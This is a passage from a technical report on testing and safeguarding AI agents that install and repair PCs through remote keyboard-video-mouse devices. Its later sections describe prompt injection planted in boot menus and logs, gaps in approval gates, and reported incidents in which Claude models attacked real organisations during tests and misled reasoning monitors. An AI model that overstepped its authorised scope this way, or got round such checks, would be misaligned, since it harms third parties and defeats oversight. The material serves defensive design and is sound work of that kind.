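
Only the completion rate means much for a repair, since a server with most of its boot loader restored still doesn't start. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks, graders and settings differ.

Steel lists only one Gemini 4 model, Argon, and has no result for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Those two models, the newest, do have scores on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks in Windows and Linux. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that this is also a partial-credit measure, and that the scores cover 122 tasks for GPT-6.2 Astra and 113 for Fable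 5.2. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), agents in that test can use a terminal as well as the screen, so it is a weaker guide to an agent that has only the screen.

The same problem affects some results on desktop benchmarks. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) runs shell commands inside the virtual machine, while the main official baselines typically use only screen actions. The screen-only results are the closer comparison for a hardware-level agent.

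The way agents failed in *OSWorld 2.0* is the clearest finding to apply to these tasks. The models handled individual clicks and commands well, but they dropped constraints, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. They used under 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and scores have risen a lot since. Still, guessing is especially harmful in this work, because an agent that guesses between two disks will erase the wrong one half the time.

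Clicking accuracy has become less of a worry. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right point in a screenshot, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That will help in a graphical installer. But these scores don't measure whether an agent can press a key within a two-second window, or handle a picture that disappears during a restart or a keyboard that types the wrong characters.

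### Terminal-Bench's two Windows tasks

Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes writing a task in which an agent working at a Linux command line had to install Windows XP in a virtual machine, using the open-source program QEMU. It also had to create an administrator account called tb-admin and leave the machine at its login screen.

In the intended solution, the agent unpacks the installation disc, adds an answer file with dozens of settings, and builds a new bootable disc that installs without any input on the installer's screens. If a setting is missing, the installer stops at a prompt and the task fails. The task therefore measures how well an agent prepares an unattended installation rather than how well it reads installer screens.

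Bercovich's test mostly checked the disk. It searched for the fingerprints of 12 Windows files and for a picture that would exist only if the setup scripts had created the account. It also compared the login screen with stored screenshots. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes under emulation, and agents had two hours for the whole task. Terminal-Bench 1.0 did not include the task because it took too long to run and made the logistics difficult.

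A later task by Bercovich, for Windows 3.11, was accepted into the benchmark. The agent must set up QEMU so that another program can send key presses to the virtual machine. QEMU allows this in several ways, including over a network port or through a special file called a socket. The test accepts only a socket at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, but the prompt doesn't give that path. An agent could therefore fail even if Windows 3.11 ran perfectly and the keyboard connection worked.

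*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault, which an auditing program based on Claude Opus 4.7 found and a human reviewer agreed was real. Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently proposed a fix. If a team reports that its model can't do the unrepaired task, we learn almost nothing about whether the model can install or run Windows, because the agent may have chosen another path for the socket or run out of time during a slow emulated start.

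Newer overall scores don't show whether an agent can do these tasks either. Sen (2026) reports in *KISS Sorcar* that an open-source agent with Claude Opus 4.6 passed 62.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the Windows task changes the total score by about one point. OpenAI reports 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for GPT-6 Astra, up from 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, also without results for individual tasks.

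Wang and colleagues used a program to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of them. People who reviewed 56 of these findings fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The true share may therefore be a bit lower, unless the program also missed many faults. Leaving out the flagged tasks raised the average score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%. Faults can also raise scores. Bercovich cites an audit of five terminal benchmarks in which agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks by cheating.

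### Setting up a fair test

Before any agent tries a task, a person should do it on the same equipment from the same written instructions, without knowing how the test checks the result. Wang and colleagues suggest imagining five competent people doing this. If most of their results would fail the check, the task is at fault. The instructions should describe the finished state, such as "Ubuntu on the disk with this serial number, reachable over SSH", and let the agent decide which keys to press.

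The test machines need to differ in ways that cause trouble for agents. A reasonable set would be a desktop PC with a graphical firmware menu, an older one with a text menu, a business laptop with AMT, a server with a BMC, and a PC with a German keyboard layout. Virtual machines are good for repeated runs because the host can restore a snapshot in seconds, but those on one host usually share the same firmware menu. At least one of the physical machines should be a model that nobody used while developing the agent. Otherwise the agent may pass only because someone has recorded the right keys for those particular menus.

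These cases cover most of what can go wrong:

| Case | Starting state | Right result | Check after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one firmware setting | Virtualisation support off, BitLocker on | That setting on, nothing else changed | Firmware variables before and after; Windows starts without a recovery prompt |
| Install on a named disk | Two disks of the same model, both with files | New system on the named disk | Fingerprint of the other disk |
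| Named disk missing | Neither serial number matches | The agent stops and reports it | Fingerprints of both disks |
| Power cut | The test program cuts the power while the installer copies files | A report, and no second erase without approval | Disk contents and the log of keys sent |
| Repair | GRUB's menu file deleted | Two starts to a login prompt with no keys pressed | Fingerprints of the owner's files |
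| No recovery key | A BitLocker prompt, and an owner who has no key | The agent stops and asks | The encrypted disk is unchanged |
| Bad picture | Screenshots arrive ten seconds late | Same as without the delay | Same as without the delay |

In the two-disk case, the test program should choose the named disk at random for each run and swap the order in which the disks appear. If the right disk is always first, an agent that accepts the installer's suggestion gets a perfect score.

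Agents that always attempt something do badly when the right result is to stop. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents operate Windows only through its screen, included 12 impossible tasks among its 181, with missing files or accounts the agent couldn't log in to, and gave credit for recognising them. The best model succeeded on only about 20% of all tasks, but the models tested were at least a generation older than today's. *OSWorld 2.0* has a simulated user who knows certain facts and gives them only when asked. An installation test could likewise simulate an owner who knows the disk's serial number or who has lost the recovery key.

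The test program should cut the power at random moments, but never during a firmware update unless somebody has the equipment to rewrite the chip. Bercovich also warns against telling an agent how many minutes it has left, because the agents became irrational toward the end. A generous time limit is better, with the elapsed time recorded separately, so that a slow success isn't counted as a failure.

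### Checking without the screen

A screenshot of a login prompt is weak evidence of a correct installation, because an agent that misread the screen during the job may misread it at the end. The test program should therefore disconnect the agent and check the machine another way. On a virtual machine, the host can read the disk image. On a physical machine, the program can boot a small checking system over the network, or a person can read the disk on another computer.

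To check the disk that the agent should have left alone, it is enough to compare SHA-256 hashes of the whole disk from before and after the run. Hashing a small disk is quick, taking four minutes for 120 GB at 500 MB per second. Windows changes its disk every time it starts, so in the firmware cases the program should compare only the owner's files.

Firmware settings are harder to check because some stored values change at every start, even when nobody uses the menu. Restarting the machine a few times before the test shows which values to ignore. The program should then compare all the others, not only the one the task named. If the firmware hides its settings from the operating system, a person has to go through the menu pages and compare them with photographs.

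A model can help judge things that are hard to check by program, such as whether the agent's report describes the fault correctly, but it shouldn't decide whether the job succeeded. When Li and colleagues compared a model's grades with those of two people, the correlation was 0.91 for intermediate steps but only 0.83 for the final result. Any model used for grading should at least be different from the agent's. *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same model as agent, grader and simulated user, so that model's weaknesses could affect the score through all three roles.

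Test results should also include whether the agent's final report is accurate. Suppose agent A repairs 90 of 100 PCs and correctly reports the ten failures, while agent B repairs 95 and reports success on all 100. B has the higher success rate, but A is better for unattended work. A technician only has to visit the ten PCs that A reported as failures, but would have to check all 100 of B's to find the five that are still broken.

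### Why small error rates add up

Long jobs are hard to finish even when each step is easy. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the job, its chance of completing 60 steps is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If the agent catches and undoes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance rises to about 94%.

| Job | Steps | 99% per step | Same, with nine in ten errors undone |
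|---|---|---|---|
| Change one firmware setting | 20 | 82% | 98% |
| Repair, or a short installation | 60 | 55% | 94% |
| The Ubuntu installation estimated earlier | 80 | 45% | 92% |
| An average *OSWorld 2.0* task | 318 | 4% | 73% |

The 318 steps are the average number of tool calls Claude Opus 4.7 needed. The model completed well over 4% of those tasks, which suggests that it was either more than 99% reliable per step or recovering from a fair number of its errors.

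To have a 99% chance of completing 60 steps, the agent can make only about one lasting error in 6,000 steps. Hardly any model will read screens that accurately, so the practical solution is to check after every key press, as in the loop described earlier. The controlling program has to do the checking, because the models in *OSWorld 2.0* did little of it on their own.

The calculation treats errors as independent, but often they aren't. A model that misreads a highlighted line will probably misread it again on a second look, so "nine in ten" may be optimistic for the screens that matter. Errors also do more damage at some steps than at others, so the storage confirmation needs a separate test with its own failure rate.

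### How many runs are enough

Running a new test case five times helps find faults in the test itself. Bercovich runs tasks in batches of five, then reads the logs of the failures to decide whether each task was hard or unfair. In one case, GPT-5 opened the text editor nano and got stuck in it, which the pass rate alone would not have shown. The example is relevant here because installers and setup menus are also full-screen text programs.

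Five runs can't show that an agent is reliable, however, and neither can 30. If an agent fails one time in ten, it will still get through 30 runs without a failure about 4% of the time. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, a clean record therefore leaves quite high failure rates possible:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
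| 300 | 1% |

As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate is three divided by the number of runs without a failure. If one run fails, showing a rate under 1% takes about 470 runs instead of 300. An agent's true failure rate also has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails one run in 300 on average gets through 300 runs without a failure only 37% of the time, and one that fails one in 1,000 does so 74% of the time.

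At the estimated $9.30 and 30 minutes each, 300 complete installations would cost about $2,800 and take 150 hours, or 15 hours on ten machines, plus the time to restore the disks. For comparison, Steel puts the cost of one pass of Claude Opus 4.7 through the 108 tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* at about $3,870.

Repeating only the dangerous step 300 times takes less time than repeating the whole task. The test program can save a virtual machine at the storage screen, along with the agent's notes up to that point, and start every run from there. At three minutes a run, 300 runs take 15 hours on one virtual machine. The other screens need perhaps 30 complete runs, because mistakes there waste time but don't destroy data. openQA could start these runs and keep the screenshots.

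Three hundred clean runs on one PC support the 1% figure only for that PC model and firmware version. If a company spreads the runs over ten models instead, it has 30 on each, and any one of the ten could still have a failure rate near 10%. Before trusting an agent with a PC model it hasn't seen, the company should test it on that model, even if only a few times.

### Comparing the agent with a person

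The fairest baseline is a technician who does the same tasks through the same IP-KVM, since someone standing at the machine has a better view and a faster keyboard. The test should record the total time and how many minutes a person has to pay attention. File copying takes as long for a technician as for an agent, but the technician can do something else meanwhile.

When an agent does the job, a person still spends time setting it up, approving the disk, checking the result and cleaning up after failures. Suppose a technician needs 40 minutes of attention to install a server remotely, and the agent needs 20 minutes of a person's time, as in the earlier comparison with answer files. If each failure adds an hour of work for that person, the agent saves time as long as it fails in fewer than one run in three.

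Few owners would accept an agent that bad, so time saved is a poor pass mark on its own. Testers should count failures that lose data separately, against a limit the owner sets before seeing any results. They should also give the technician the same cases, including the two nearly identical disks. People choose the wrong disk too, and it's hard to judge whether an agent's error rate is acceptable without knowing theirs.

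The results apply only to the tested combination of model, controlling program and control device. When a provider replaces the model or an update changes the device's firmware, the 30 complete runs and the storage test need repeating, which is much easier if the tester has kept the saved machines and checks.

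## Limiting the harm an agent can do

Most mistakes an agent makes before the operating system starts cost only time, because Escape or a restart undoes them. A few destroy data or leave a machine that nobody can reach. Before the job starts, it helps to sort the actions it may involve by what undoing them would take:

| What undoes it | Examples | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | Taking a screenshot, reading a log | The agent |
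| Escape or a restart | Moving a highlight, an unsaved firmware setting, a one-time boot choice | The agent |
| A note of the earlier state | A saved firmware setting, a renamed driver file | The agent, once it has saved the note |
| A visit to the machine | USB ports turned off in setup, a lost firmware password, an interrupted firmware update | A person, beforehand |
| Nothing | An erased disk with no backup, a cleared TPM when nobody has the recovery key | A person, for that machine |

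Preparation can move an action up the table by making it easier to recover from. If the agent clears the TPM, an owner who has the BitLocker recovery key spends a minute typing it in, but an owner without the key loses everything on the disk. Backups help too, but people often discover that a backup doesn't work only when they need it, so somebody should restore a few files from it before the agent starts.

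### Erased disks, broken firmware and lockouts

Checking the serial number makes an agent unlikely to erase the wrong disk. Unplugging the other disk makes that mistake impossible, but someone has to visit the machine to do it, which is worthwhile when that disk holds the only copy of some data.

If the power goes while a firmware update is writing to the chip, the machine may then show nothing on screen. Some boards keep a second copy of the firmware or can reload it from a USB stick, but on others somebody has to rewrite the chip with special equipment. An agent is most likely to cause this failure by mistaking a long black screen for a crash and forcing a restart. The controlling program should therefore block the power button and all key presses from the start of the update until the machine has booted again, and only a person should be able to lift the block. Some updates really do hang,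 and the person then has very little information for deciding whether to force a restart. It is sensible to wait several times as long as the maker estimates the update will take.

An agent should never set a firmware password, because forgetting it can lock the user out, and on many business laptops only the maker can remove it. OpenAI tells developers to have the user take over for the final step of any password change, and that rule suits firmware passwords too.

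DustinTrap's kvm-pilot has a health check that looks for an independent way to reset a hung machine and reports a critical problem if there is none. DustinTrap intends this result to block any destructive action that follows. In the project's demonstration, the check reports this problem, and the power cycle that follows is only a dry run. However, the check covers only the reset routes that work when it runs, and the next action might cut them off. On some servers the BMC shares a network port with the operating system, so one wrong setting can disconnect both.

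### Why key presses are hard to sort

Cutting the power always does the same thing, so a program can ask for approval each time. But the Enter key opens a submenu in firmware setup, starts a system in a boot menu, erases a disk in an installer's confirmation box, and runs whatever is on the line at a command prompt. A program that receives only the key press can't tell which of these will happen.

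A program that checks the agent's keystrokes has to judge each key together with the screen. The stricter way is to keep pictures of screens where Enter is known to be harmless and ask for approval on all others. This works well on a machine the agent visits often, but on an unfamiliar one nearly every screen needs approval. The looser way is to ask only when the screen contains words such as "erase", "format" or "all data". This causes few interruptions but misses warnings in other languages and boxes that contain only "Continue?". For an unfamiliar machine, the best compromise is probably to combine the word search with a second model that looks at the same picture.

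Commands are a little easier to check, because the program types the line itself and can inspect it before pressing Enter. It can block `mkfs`, `wipefs` or `dd` this way, but inspecting the line doesn't show what a script will do when it runs. Account permissions won't block a harmful script either, because the agent normally has full administrator rights in a rescue system.

Running actions in batches weakens all these checks. OpenAI's computer-use tool can return several actions to run before the next screenshot, and the program that runs them should stop each batch at the first key that could confirm something.

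### Screens that mislead by accident

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, measured how agents cope when the screen isn't as they expect. They disturbed each of 369 desktop tasks in nine non-malicious ways. The best existing agent they tested was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens. They also built an improved version, trained on disturbed screens and paired with an "onlooker", a second model that checks the starting state and describes what changed after each step.

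| Condition | Tasks completed by UI-TARS | By the improved version |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Network down | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Unexpected login request | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 21.5% |

The paper gives UI-TARS an average of 18.74%, but that figure includes the undisturbed tasks. Over the nine disturbances alone the average is 18.1%.

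The onlooker and extra training doubled the scores for pop-ups and login requests but made almost no difference when the resolution changed. That is a problem for work during start-up, when the resolution often changes. Keyboard control avoids it in menus. Elsewhere, the program should convert click positions again for every screenshot.

The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers allowed only ten steps per task, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. The kinds of mistake are more useful. Agents clicked on pop-ups that weren't in the way, and when something else changed the screen, they often attributed the change to their own last action. They also kept trying when there was no network connection or when a login required a password they didn't have. A repair agent could easily do the same at a BitLocker prompt, and an onlooker that checks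 the starting state is a simple safeguard against this. However, the onlooker sees the same screen image as the agent, so it can misread it in the same way.

### Text that someone planted

A prompt injection is text written to look like an instruction and placed where an AI model will read it. Web pages are the usual place, but a PC with no running operating system has many others. Anyone who once had administrator rights on the machine could have given a boot entry or disk label any name they liked. An attacker who never got in can still put text in the logs that an agent reads from a rescue system, because a server usually records the user name from a failed SSH login.

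*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempted attacks on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and concealed it, and 8,648 attacks met this standard. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The tasks covered tool use, coding and computer use, but the paper gives no separate results for anything like a boot menu.

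Those rates could be too high for a repair job, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which somebody planting text on a broken PC normally can't. They could also be too low, because they are averages over all attempts, and an attacker would use a text that had already worked. Attacks that succeeded against the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

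Some models have quickly become more resistant to attack. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a drop in attack success rate from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6 in a browser test that allowed attackers repeated attempts. In the competition, a model's family and training affected its resistance more than its general ability did, so the most capable model isn't necessarily the most resistant.

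Under OpenAI's rule, only the user's direct instructions count as permission, however urgent the text on the screen looks. Applied literally, the rule would stop an installation, because installers give instructions such as "remove the disc and press Enter". In a workable version, the agent may follow on-screen instructions on how to do a step that is already part of the job, but not instructions that add a step, choose a different disk or ask for a secret. This still depends on the model following the rule, so limiting what a deceived agent could give away is a stronger protection. If the controlling program holds the recovery key for this one PC and types it itself, the model never needs the keys for the other 299. A fake password prompt looks the same as a real one in a screenshot, so it could still capture that one key.

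### Pursuing the task past its limits

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access and had asked them to break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text. Because of a configuration mistake, the test machines were connected to the internet. In seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models attacked real organisations.

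The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to cause harm to finish the task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later reran the model from points in the middle of that run, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional company.

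*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had trusted the models' own statements too much. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has since agreed to investigate.

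A model can do well on one kind of safety test and badly on another. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In a simulated copy of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models correctly identified the copy as a simulation.

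An agent that repairs PCs isn't told to attack anything, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But people do give repair agents similar labels, such as "this is a test machine, the disks don't matter". If somebody has connected the wrong PC, an agent that finds family photographs on the disk might conclude that they are sample data and continue. The owner shouldn't count on the agent to notice the mistake.

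#### Isolate the target with cables

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. For a hardware-level agent, the equivalent is physical:

- Unplug every disk that the job doesn't need.
- Connect the target to no network, or to one with no route to anything important. Restricting the agent's own program isn't enough, because the agent can type network commands on the target.
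- Use one control device for each target. If a switch connects one device to several computers, the agent is a single key combination away from the wrong one.
- Before the job, try to reach an outside address from the target and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic lists a missing check of this kind among the things that could have prevented the incidents.

Some jobs are hard to do on an isolated machine. Windows 11 setup normally requires internet access, and many installers download packages, so the owner may need a local package server or a short, supervised connection. If the model runs in the cloud, the control device needs a network too. That network should be separate from the target's, though flaws in the control device can still link them.

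It is also worth naming in the instructions the machine and disks that the agent may touch, and ruling out everything else. Anthropic thought a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Signs that an attack wasn't authorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead with it. However, the reruns of Mythos 5 suggest that instructions alone won't stop every model.

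#### Check what the agent does, not what it explains

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated.

A person who approves an agent's actions can be misled in the same way. If the approver sees only "Confirm installation on the empty test disk", they are judging the agent's description of the action. The controlling program should build the request itself and include the current screenshot, the exact key it is about to send, and the disk's serial number and contents as the target printed them.

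### The permission gates in kvm-pilot

DustinTrap's kvm-pilot has the most fully documented set of limits among the tools described here. They sit in the server between the model and the control device, so they apply whatever the model decides:

| Limit | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The agent can take screenshots and read the power state and logs, but can't act | Screenshots may contain secrets |
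| Dry run | The server logs each action it would have sent, and sends nothing | The screen never changes, so the agent can rehearse only its next step |
| Permission for each class of action | The operator separately allows power, keyboard and mouse, virtual media, configuration, SSH, restarting the control device, and writing to outside services | The keyboard can do the work of several other classes |
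| Approval for each action | A person agrees, and the server issues a signed receipt that works once | With some client programs, the agent can approve its own action |
| Audit trail | The server records the approvals | The agent's recent-action journal disappears when the server restarts |

DustinTrap recommends starting with read-only mode, then moving to dry run, then granting permissions one class at a time. The operator enables each class of permissions with a server setting, such as `KVM_PILOT_MCP_ALLOW_POWER`, which the model has no tool to change. However, a coding agent with a command line on the same computer might be able to edit the file that holds the setting. Running the server on another machine or under another user account prevents this.

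The receipts stop an agent from using one approval twice. If a person approves a restart, the agent has to ask again before a second one. An operator can also grant a standing approval with a limited scope and duration, which is useful for a long installation.

The keyboard is the largest gap. kvm-pilot sorts key combinations by their effect, so Ctrl+Alt+Del needs power permission as well as approval, and an agent with only keyboard permission can't use it to restart the machine. But that agent can still restart the machine by typing `reboot` at a logged-in command prompt or choosing "Save and exit" in the firmware menu. It can also change the boot order in setup with the arrow keys, although kvm-pilot's function for setting the boot device needs configuration permission. Pressing Enter needs the same permission whether it moves through a menu or erases a disk.

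In kvm-pilot, each mouse click must include a reference to the screenshot on which the agent based it. The server refuses the click if that screenshot is more than 60 seconds old, or if the machine has restarted or changed its virtual media since. The function for pressing a single key takes no such reference, so anyone using kvm-pilot for installations should compare the screen again before every key that confirms something, as in the loop described earlier.

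The approval step depends on the program that connects the model to the server. If that program can ask a person, the person decides. Otherwise, the agent only has to add `confirm=true` to its request, provided the operator's policy allows this. Harness' *Approvals and safety* describes a stricter software-delivery tool that stops the operation when it can't get confirmation. Stopping is the better default for anything in the bottom two rows of the first table. The kvm-pilot Python library is even less strict and allows every action by default, so a script that uses it directly runs without any approval step.

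Other tools have fewer or different safeguards. According to PyPI's page for mcp-kvm, one setting blocks the most dangerous shortcuts by default, and audit logs come only with the developers' commercial platform. According to Glama, KVMFleet, which manages many control devices, doesn't let operators approve their own access requests and applies the same rules and rate limits to agents as to people. It also returns each refusal to the model as text. That helps an agent correct itself, but one that puts finishing the task ahead of following the rules could use the text to look for a way around them.

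### How often to ask for approval

In the Ubuntu installation estimated earlier, the agent makes about 80 model calls. Suppose 50 of them send a key press and a person needs 15 seconds to review each request. The reviews add 12.5 minutes to the 20 minutes of attention the job already takes, for a total of 32.5 minutes. A technician working remotely would need 40 minutes, so the saving falls from 20 minutes to 7.5, and the person must stay at the screen throughout.

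The person will probably also stop reading the requests. After 49 harmless requests to press Tab or Enter, one to press the key that erases the disk looks much like the rest. Asking about every key can therefore be less safe than asking about four or five.

OpenAI advises agents to do as much safe work as they can and ask immediately before the risky step. An agent can ask about several risky steps at once if they are clear and about to happen, but it shouldn't ask for agreement to steps it hasn't worked out yet. For an installation, that means asking once, at the storage screen, to confirm the machine and the disk, and again only if the agent wants to force the power off, erase anything else or enter a secret that nobody has agreed to. OpenAI also says that advance permission can be enough for "are you sure?" warnings, while deleting data always needs a fresh confirmation. The installer's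 last warning is an "are you sure?" warning about deleting data, so the agent should follow the rule for deletion.

The storage screen stays open for hours, so a person has time to answer a request for approval. A GRUB countdown or a two-second window for the setup key can expire before anyone answers, so a person has to approve the restart and the timed key presses together, beforehand. If nobody answers, the agent should leave the screen as it is.

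### A record that starts before the operating system

Windows' event log, security software and a shell's command history all need a running operating system, so they record nothing while an agent is in the firmware menu or a boot loader. An installer or rescue system normally keeps its logs in memory, and they are lost at the restart unless something copies them to disk. The installed system may later show that a setting has changed, and a server's BMC may list the restarts, but neither shows which keys the agent pressed. Even after sign-in, Windows detects only a USB keyboard, and its log gives the same account name as if a person at the desk had signed in.

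The record of an agent's actions has to come from outside the target. For each action, the controlling program should save the screenshot before it, the exact keys or click, the result the model predicted, the screenshot after it and any approval. It should also log changes to power and virtual media, and use its own clock because the target's may be wrong. Continuous video can capture messages that appear briefly between actions. At one picture per second and about 150 kilobytes each, a half-hour job takes about 270 megabytes, which is small enough to keep for every run.

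A log of everything an agent types and sees could also expose passwords and recovery keys. TinyPilot's *Practical Audit Logging for KVM over IP* describes a prototype log that leaves out key presses, pasted text and video for this reason. The prototype records logins, sessions, power actions, virtual media and the fact that somebody pasted text, and keeps these entries on the device for 14 days. The entries are enough to show who probably used a machine on a given night, but not whether the agent chose the wrong disk.

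For an unattended agent, the fuller record is worth its risk if the program handles secrets separately. It can log "typed the recovery key for PC 114" instead of the digits and black out the digits in screenshots. Encrypted storage and a fixed deletion date reduce the remaining risk. Blacking out can also hide evidence that a fake prompt deceived the agent, so the rest of each screenshot should stay visible.

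The record of the agent's actions should be on a machine the agent can't write to. kvm-pilot's journal of recent actions exists only in memory, and DustinTrap warns that an empty journal after a restart doesn't mean nothing happened. KVMFleet links its log entries with hashes, so an entry that has been changed no longer matches the ones after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate the hashes, but a daily copy of the latest hash on another system would reveal this.

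Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic found its first three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 old test runs, and some of the incidents dated back to April. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out some of the runs with internet access. At a company with a few dozen repairs a month, one person can check the screenshots around every confirmed erase and forced power-off in a few minutes, and a program can flag any run in which the agent pressed a key on a screen it hadn't classified.

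## Securing the control device and the target

Limits on the agent, such as kvm-pilot's permission gates, don't stop someone who gets into the control device another way. An intruder can see the target's screen, send it keystrokes and, on most models, attach a disk image, and could also send the agent false images of the screen. A person who approves an erase after comparing serial numbers on a captured screen is trusting the control device, and so is an agent that reads an SSH fingerprint from it.

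### Nine flaws in four cheap IP-KVMs

The most detailed public test of cheap control devices is Eclypsium's *Your KVM is the Weak Link*, a security company's study from March 2026. Two researchers, Reynaldo Vasquez Garcia and Paul Asadoorian, examined four IP-KVMs that cost roughly $30 to $100 and found nine vulnerabilities:

| Weakness | Device | What an intruder could do | First fixed version |
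|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without a maker's signature | GL.iNet Comet, JetKVM | Install altered software on the device | 1.8.2, 0.5.4 |
| No limit on password guesses | GL.iNet Comet, JetKVM | Log in, if the password is weak | 1.8.2, 0.5.4 |
| Wi-Fi settings open without a login | Sipeed NanoKVM | Move the device to another network, or crash it | 2.3.1 |
| File upload open without a login | Angeet ES3 | Replace the device's own files | None listed |
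| Input run as a command | Angeet ES3 | Run commands on the device | None listed |
| Open debug port on the circuit board | GL.iNet Comet | Take full control, after opening the case | 1.8.2 |
| Unchecked certificates at first start | GL.iNet Comet | Cut the device off from GL.iNet's cloud service | 1.8.2 |

Eclypsium's patch details are unreliable. It says in one place that GL.iNet plans to fix the debug port and the update check, and in another that GL.iNet has no such plan. It also advises Comet owners to install version 1.7.2 or later, but 1.7.2 still has all four of the Comet's flaws.

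The versions in the table come from vulnerability databases and from GL.iNet. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, lists 1.8.2 as the first Comet version with a proper update check and the first to fix the debug port flaw. GL.iNet's *Security Advisories (Vulnerabilities and CVEs) April 15 2026* (2026) lists all four flaws as fixed in 1.8.2, though it mistakenly repeats the update flaw's description for two of the others. The advisory also covers the GL-RM1PE, the model DustinTrap tested with kvm-pilot.

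NVD's *CVE-2026-32296 Detail* (2026) lists 2.3.1 as the fixed version for the NanoKVM, while Eclypsium lists both 2.3.1 and 2.3.6. Eclypsium also lists two fixed versions for the NanoKVM Pro, 1.2.4 and 1.2.14, so owners of either device should install the later one. For the JetKVM, MITRE's *CVE-2026-32294* (2026) and CVELogic's *jetkvm CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* both list 0.5.4.

The Angeet ES3, also sold as Yeeso, is not a safe way to connect an agent, because two flaws together give full control to anyone who can reach the device over the network, without a password. Neither NVD's *CVE-2026-32297 Detail* (2026), last changed in June, nor *CVE-2026-32298* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency INCIBE, names a fixed version.

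The update flaws were not easy to exploit, at least on the JetKVM. The device compared each update with a hash from the maker's server, which catches a damaged download but not a deliberate change, because anyone who can replace the file on the server can replace the hash too. An attacker would have had to take over that server or break the encrypted connection to it. In Eclypsium's *How Cheap KVMs Could Be Your Network's Weak Link* (2026), Asadoorian describes finding that the JetKVM at one point fetched updates without encryption, which made substitution possible. JetKVM fixed this before Asadoorian could report it, and about half a dozen later attempts to get past the encryption failed.

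Eclypsium also overstates two things. It says three of the four devices don't verify signatures on updates, but two days after the flaws became public, the researchers said they didn't think they had checked this on the NanoKVM or the ES3. It also says an intruder could bypass disk encryption by starting the target from removable media. The researchers hadn't tested starting a target that way, and a system started from an outside image normally can't read an encrypted disk without the key, though it can read everything on an unencrypted one.

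Paying more doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The researchers didn't test PiKVM's devices or the expensive models for data centres, but The Hacker News notes that Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, reported five flaws in switches from ATEN, an established maker, in 2025. runZero, which makes software for finding devices on networks, reports flaws in eight BMC products, including those of Dell, HPE and Supermicro, in *Lights Out BMC Research*. A good review is also weak evidence that a device is secure. In June 2025 runZero read the source code of six kinds of IP-KVM and gave the Comet an A-, the same grade as PiKVM. Eclypsium reported its four Comet flaws nine months later.

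### Devices open to the internet

Flaws like these matter most when strangers can reach the device. According to Eclypsium, runZero found 404 IP-KVMs exposed directly to the internet in June 2025, and the number had roughly quadrupled to 1,611 by January 2026.

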